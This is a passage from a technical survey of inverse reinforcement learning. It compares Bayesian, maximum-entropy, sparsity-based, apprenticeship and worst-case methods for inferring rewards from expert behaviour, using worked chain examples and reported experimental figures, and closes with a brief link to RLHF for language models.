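| Maximum-entropy IRL | An expert who randomises in a known way | A much smaller set of rewards | For rewards on states, often recovery up to a constant |
| Apprenticeship learning | A reward built from known features | A policy | Performance close to the expert's, or better |
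| Worst-case choice | A compatible set and a stated use | An answer for that use | The smallest possible worst-case error |
| Several environments | The same reward in all of them | One reward | Recovery up to a constant, if the environments differ enough |

### Sparsity as a belief

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stopped looking for a single reward. Their method starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the observer believes about the reward before seeing any behaviour. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the expert's actions to give an updated distribution, the posterior. The expert may make mistakes, but costly ones are rarer:

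P(a | s, R) = exp(αQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(αQ*(s, b)), summed over all actions b.

Q* is the value of taking an action and behaving optimally afterward, and α is the observer's confidence in the expert. The expert acts at random when α = 0 and almost always picks the best action when α is very large.

Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states have negligible rewards. The Laplace prior gives each state's reward r a density proportional to exp(−|r|/2σ). The logarithm of the product of these densities over all states is −‖R‖₁/2σ plus a constant, where ‖R‖₁ is the L1 norm of the rewards. Using an L1 penalty therefore amounts to assuming that rewards are probably small, and a heavier penalty corresponds to a smaller σ.

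Ramachandran and Amir also state that, for an optimal and fully known policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior. They give no proof, and the claim does not hold exactly with the likelihood above. On the three-state chain, the log-probability of "right" in a state with margin m is −log(1 + exp(−αγm)). This cannot exceed zero, so a wider margin adds almost nothing once the expert's choice is nearly certain, but the penalised programme counts every unit of margin equally. With one observation per state and α = 1, the most probable reward is zero everywhere when 1/2σ is above 1.71. Below that value, the reward in state 3 grows gradually from zero, rather than jumping as the penalised programme's reward does.

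The claim becomes exact if the likelihood is exp(β × summed margins) for compatible rewards and zero for all others, and the prior is cut off at Rmax. Then λ = 1/(2σβ). The penalty has a Bayesian meaning, but the margins are still a heuristic because these likelihoods don't sum to 1 over the policies the expert might have had, so they aren't probabilities.

Ramachandran and Amir's printed formula for the posterior also contains a slip. It treats the denominator of the likelihood as a constant, although the denominator depends on the reward. Without the denominator, a uniform prior on rewards between −1 and 1 would make (1, 1, 1) the most probable reward on the chain, because high rewards raise every action-value. Choi and Kim include the full denominator in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011).

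### What the rest of the posterior contains

A Laplace prior gives no probability to a reward of exactly zero, so neither does the posterior. Sparsity appears only when the observer uses the posterior's most probable point as the estimate.

If the observer is certain that the expert on the chain never errs, the posterior is the Laplace prior restricted to the compatible set. When the prior's average absolute reward is 1, the posterior mean is about (−0.61, −0.51, 1.16), which is equivalent to (0, 0.06, 1) and close to the sparse answer of (0, 0, 1). But under the posterior, the probability that the expert prefers state 1 to state 2 is 48 per cent. The observer therefore has hardly any idea which of the two the expert prefers, although the sparse answer gives them exactly equal rewards.

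Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward, because the value of any fixed policy is linear in the reward. The detour around state 2 from the previous section is an example, with rewards of 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 3. If the observer considers every reward in state 2 from −9 to 1 equally likely, the mean is −4. The short route is then worth 5 on average and the detour 8.1, so the learner takes the detour. Under the penalised programme, state 2 has a reward of zero, so the learner takes the short route. A prior tightly concentrated around zero would lead to the same choice, so the decision still depends on the prior, though the observer has at least stated it.

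Computing the mean is hard, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from the posterior. Their algorithm moves through the space of rewards in small steps, accepting steps towards more probable rewards more often, and updates the optimal policy only when a step changes it. They prove that about N² steps suffice for N states with a uniform prior if Rmax shrinks in proportion to 1/N. With α fixed, smaller rewards make each observed action weaker evidence. Rescaling the rewards afterwards, which they say makes the restriction harmless, doesn't undo this.

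### Tests of the Bayesian method

Ramachandran and Amir compared their Bayesian method with Ng and Russell's on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states. They used two kinds of expert, one that had learned its policy by trial and error and stopped before reaching the optimum, and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method came closer to the true reward and lost less value. They call both improvements substantial but show them only as curves, without numerical values.

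The comparison provides little evidence about sparsity. The true rewards came from a Gaussian distribution, so nearly every state had a nonzero reward. The experts were not optimal, although Ng and Russell's method requires them to be. The Bayesian method used a uniform prior, so the comparison did not test the Laplace prior.

Choi and Kim give figures for later methods. They divided a 24 × 24 grid into 36 regions, drew each region's reward from a Gaussian distribution with variance 0.1, and recorded a set of ten trajectories of 50 steps each. The table shows averages over ten such sets.

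| Method | Prior | Distance from true rewards | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable reward | Uniform | 4.45 | 0.13 |
| Most probable reward | True Gaussian | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Posterior mean | Uniform | 3.27 | 1.38 |
| Posterior mean | True Gaussian | 0.86 | 2.21 |
| Maximum-margin planning | Gaussian | 0.85 | 10.74 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Uniform | 6.05 | 0.33 |

The true rewards have a typical length of √(36 × 0.1), or about 1.9, so guessing zero for every region would have been closer to them than any method with a uniform prior. Yet one of those methods produced the policy that lost the least value. Maximum-margin planning was among the closest to the true rewards but produced by far the worst policy, which Choi and Kim attribute to the small amount of data. In this test, how close a method came to the true rewards depended mostly on its prior and was a very poor guide to the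 quality of its policy.

Choi and Kim prefer the most probable reward to the mean because the mean can be incompatible with the expert's policy. In their example, five states are in a row, and the reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and zero in between. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and otherwise left, and the other returns to the left end. The expert always chooses the first action. Even with a prior centred on the true rewards, the optimal policy for the posterior mean chooses the second action at the left end. This happens because the observer allows for mistakes by the expert, so incompatible rewards keep some probability and can move the mean outside the compatible set. If the observer rules out mistakes, the mean stays in the set because the set is convex.

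### Noisy choices as measurements

Maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assumes that the expert maximises its reward plus the entropy of its choices, a measure of how unpredictable they are. The expert therefore chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the action's expected return, including the entropy of later choices.

On the chain, with rewards on states, this gives

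log [P(right) / P(left)] = γ × (value of the state to the right − value of the state to the left),

where "the state to the left" of state 1 is state 1 itself, and likewise at the other end. An optimal expert's choice in state 1 shows only that V(2) is at least V(1). A noisy expert's choice frequencies show the difference between the two values, and the three differences together determine the reward up to a constant.

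| Intended reward | P(right) in state 1 | In state 2 | In state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 0, −5, 1 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.995 |

An optimal expert behaves identically under these two rewards, but a noisy expert goes right in state 1 about two thirds of the time under the first reward and just over a third of the time under the second.

With rewards on actions, some ambiguity is left. Shehab and colleagues use a formula from Cao and colleagues which, for a reward that doesn't change over time, reads

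R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability of the expert choosing a in s. The earlier formula for optimal experts ended with a loss L(s, a) that could be any non-negative number for actions the expert didn't take. Here the choice frequencies supply that last term, and only the values V are free.

The gain depends entirely on how the noise is modeled. If the observer doesn't know how strongly the expert values entropy, the reward's scale is unknown too. If the randomness comes from something else, as in O'Briant's test with wind, the equations give a precise but wrong answer.

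### Sparse changes over time

Shehab and colleagues add sparsity to these equations. Their expert acts for a fixed number of steps T, and its reward can change from one step to the next. The formula holds at every step, where each step has its own reward and values, and the value after the last step is zero. Any choice of the other values gives a reward that explains the policy. Among these rewards, they look for the one that changes least often.

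The assumption is powerful because it links the steps. Suppose the expert on the chain has the same six rewards, one for each state and action, in its last two steps. In the last step, the odds of going right rather than left depend only on the immediate rewards. One step earlier, they also depend on the values of the next states. Comparing the two steps gives the differences between those values, and these determine all six rewards up to a constant.

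The algorithm works backwards from the end:

1. Find the longest final stretch that a single unchanging reward can explain. Each attempt is a system of linear equations, and the algorithm finds the start of the stretch by bisection.
2. Record a change of reward at that point.
3. Repeat from there until the beginning of the episode.

Shehab and colleagues state a theorem that no other explanation has fewer changes. Their proof contains an error that can be fixed. They need to show that whether one reward can explain a stretch does not depend on the values that follow it, but they adjust only the reward at the stretch's last time step, so the reward is no longer constant. Applying potential shaping at every time step of the stretch repairs the proof.

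The theorem doesn't guarantee a unique explanation with the fewest changes. Other explanations may have equally few changes at different times, and a stretch of one step leaves a free value in every state.

Their second method assumes the rewards are mixtures of a few fixed patterns, so it arranges them in a matrix with one column per step and seeks a matrix of low rank. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so they minimise the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which stands in for rank as the L1 norm stands in for the number of nonzero entries. In the grid with new walls, this method came close to the best possible policy, while two earlier methods did worse than keeping the old policy. The comparison was uneven, since one earlier method had far fewer demonstrations and the other assumed a reward that does not change over time.

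Sparsity can be more useful here than in the penalised programme for two reasons. First, the Bellman inequalities always allow the zero reward, under which every policy is optimal, and the penalty favours it, so only the margins counteract the penalty. In the maximum-entropy equations, the reward must reproduce the logarithms of the choice probabilities, which the zero reward cannot do unless the expert chooses all actions equally often. Second, counting changes in the reward gives a measure that does not depend on where zero is set, because adding the same constant at every step leaves the number of changes the same.

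### Matching the expert without finding its reward

Abbeel and Ng do not try to recover the reward. Like Ng and Russell in the case of recorded trajectories, they assume that it is a weighted sum of k known features, so a policy's value depends only on the discounted total of each feature it collects. If the learner's totals are within ε of the expert's in Euclidean distance, its value is also within ε of the expert's for any weights with an L1 norm of at most 1.

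Like Ng and Russell's, their algorithm builds up a list of rival policies, but it picks the weights under which the expert's lead over the best rival is largest. When that lead falls below ε, some random mixture of the rivals comes close enough to the expert. To guarantee this with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

expert trajectories. For k = 64 and γ = 0.99, getting within 1 per cent of the largest possible value, with a 5 per cent chance of failure, requires about 10 million.

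In practice, a few trajectories were enough. Abbeel and Ng tested a 128 × 128 grid with 64 regions, about one in ten of which had a nonzero reward. The algorithm needed even fewer trajectories when they specified those regions in advance. Knowing where the zeros are therefore helps, but here the algorithm did not have to infer their locations.

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, reduced the whole task to one linear programme. It differs from Ng and Russell's in what it solves for. The unknowns are x(s, a), the learner's discounted number of visits to each state-action pair, and no reward appears among them:

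maximise B

subject to

- B ≤ Σ Rᵢ(s, a) x(s, a) − (the expert's value under Rᵢ), for each basic reward Rᵢ,
- Σ x(s, a) over actions = P(start in s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′), for each state s, and
- x(s, a) ≥ 0.

The second condition ensures that some policy produces these visits. In each state, the learner then chooses each action in proportion to its visits. Syed and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted average of the basic rewards, with no negative weights. A learner that beats the expert by at least B on every basic reward therefore also beats the expert by at least B on the true reward.

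How much this achieves depends on the basic rewards. If each state of the chain has its own basic reward and the agent starts in state 1, more visits to one state mean fewer to another, so B is zero and the learner reproduces the expert's visits. If the observer instead knows that only states 2 and 3 can have rewards, and watches a bad expert who always goes left, the learner can divide nine discounted visits equally between those two states. It then beats the expert by 4.5, whatever the two states' weights.

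The linear programme is fast. In Syed and colleagues' test on a 48 × 48 grid with 2,304 regions, it took 11 seconds to reach 95 per cent of the expert's value, while the fastest rival took 1,128. It did less well in a driving simulator with experts who were poor by the standards of the true reward. For an expert who cared only about speed, the expert's average value was 8.25, compared with 8.84 for the linear programme and 9.83 for an older, iterative algorithm. Both algorithms have the same guarantee, and Syed and colleagues suggest that several policies satisfy it equally well and that the linear programme returns a poor one. If so, the method still has to break ties, but between policies instead of rewards.

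### Choosing by the worst case

Metelli and colleagues estimate the set of compatible rewards but don't choose from it. Someone who has to make a decision needs a single answer, and Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a rule for choosing one. The observer states what the reward is for and how to measure the error, then picks the answer whose largest error over all compatible rewards is smallest.

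They illustrate this with a driver who is late and drives at 100 km/h where the limit is 50. The driver may speed always or only when late. The safest guess for the driver's speed on a day without time pressure is 75 km/h, which is at most 25 km/h off. Neither explanation predicts 75, so the best prediction can come from a reward that the observer knows to be wrong.

In the detour example, the short route's value minus the detour's lies between −8.1 and 1.9. Using the midpoint, −3.1, as the estimate gives an error of at most 5. A learner can lose at most 1.9 by taking the detour, compared with 8.1 by taking the short route. The worst-case rule therefore selects the detour, as does the Bayesian observer with a uniform prior, but the penalised programme does not.

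For imitation in the original environment, the sparse reward (0, 0, 1) is a perfect choice by this standard, because the expert's policy is the only optimal one under it. Lazzati and Metelli point out that such a reward leads to zero loss under every compatible reward. For a different use, the choice has to be computed again from the set of compatible rewards.

They give an algorithm for one such use, estimating how much the expert would prefer one policy to another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in value that the evidence allows and returns the midpoint. In a small road simulation with six pieces of evidence, these were −0.62 and 1.02, so the algorithm returned 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. The true difference was 0.39. An estimate from an arbitrary compatible reward could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

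It is useful to know that the range is so wide that it does not even settle which policy the expert prefers. Its width also depends on the bounds the observer places on the rewards. Without bounds, one could multiply a compatible reward by any positive number and it would remain compatible, so the worst case would usually be infinite.

### Watching the expert elsewhere

More data can replace all of these rules, provided that it comes from somewhere new. For noisy experts with rewards on actions, Cao and colleagues give the condition for two environments. Each environment allows a family of rewards, one for every choice of values, and the true reward belongs to both families. Let V and W be changes to the values in the first and second environments. The reward is determined up to a constant if the equation

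V(s) − γ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) V(s′) = W(s) − γ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) W(s′), for every s and a,

holds only when V and W are constant. On the chain, it is enough to watch the expert before and after the two actions swap effects. Two different discount factors in the same environment would also do.

Observing an optimal expert in a new environment reveals more about the rewards only if the environment offers new choices. When rewards depend only on states, swapping what the actions do adds no information, because the expert swaps its actions too, visits the same states, and satisfies the same Bellman inequalities. Amin and colleagues let the experimenter design the tasks and add known rewards to them, which makes a binary search possible. Suppose the expert can settle permanently either in state 2 or in state 1 with a known bonus. The choice shows whether state 2's advantage over state 1 is larger than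 the bonus. If that advantage could be anything from −9 to 1, ten such choices narrow it to a range about 0.01 wide.

This requires an expert who is available for experiments and has the same reward in every task. An observer who has only recordings from one environment still has to choose a rule for selecting among the compatible rewards.

### Language models

Lazzati and Metelli treat IRL and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which infers a reward from people's comparisons of two outputs, as versions of the same problem. One of the uses they analyse comes from the training of InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model. That kind of training fits a reward to comparisons and does not use Ng and Russell's linear programme. The programme would also be impractical there, because it needs at least one variable for every state, and a language model's states are all the texts it might have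 to continue.
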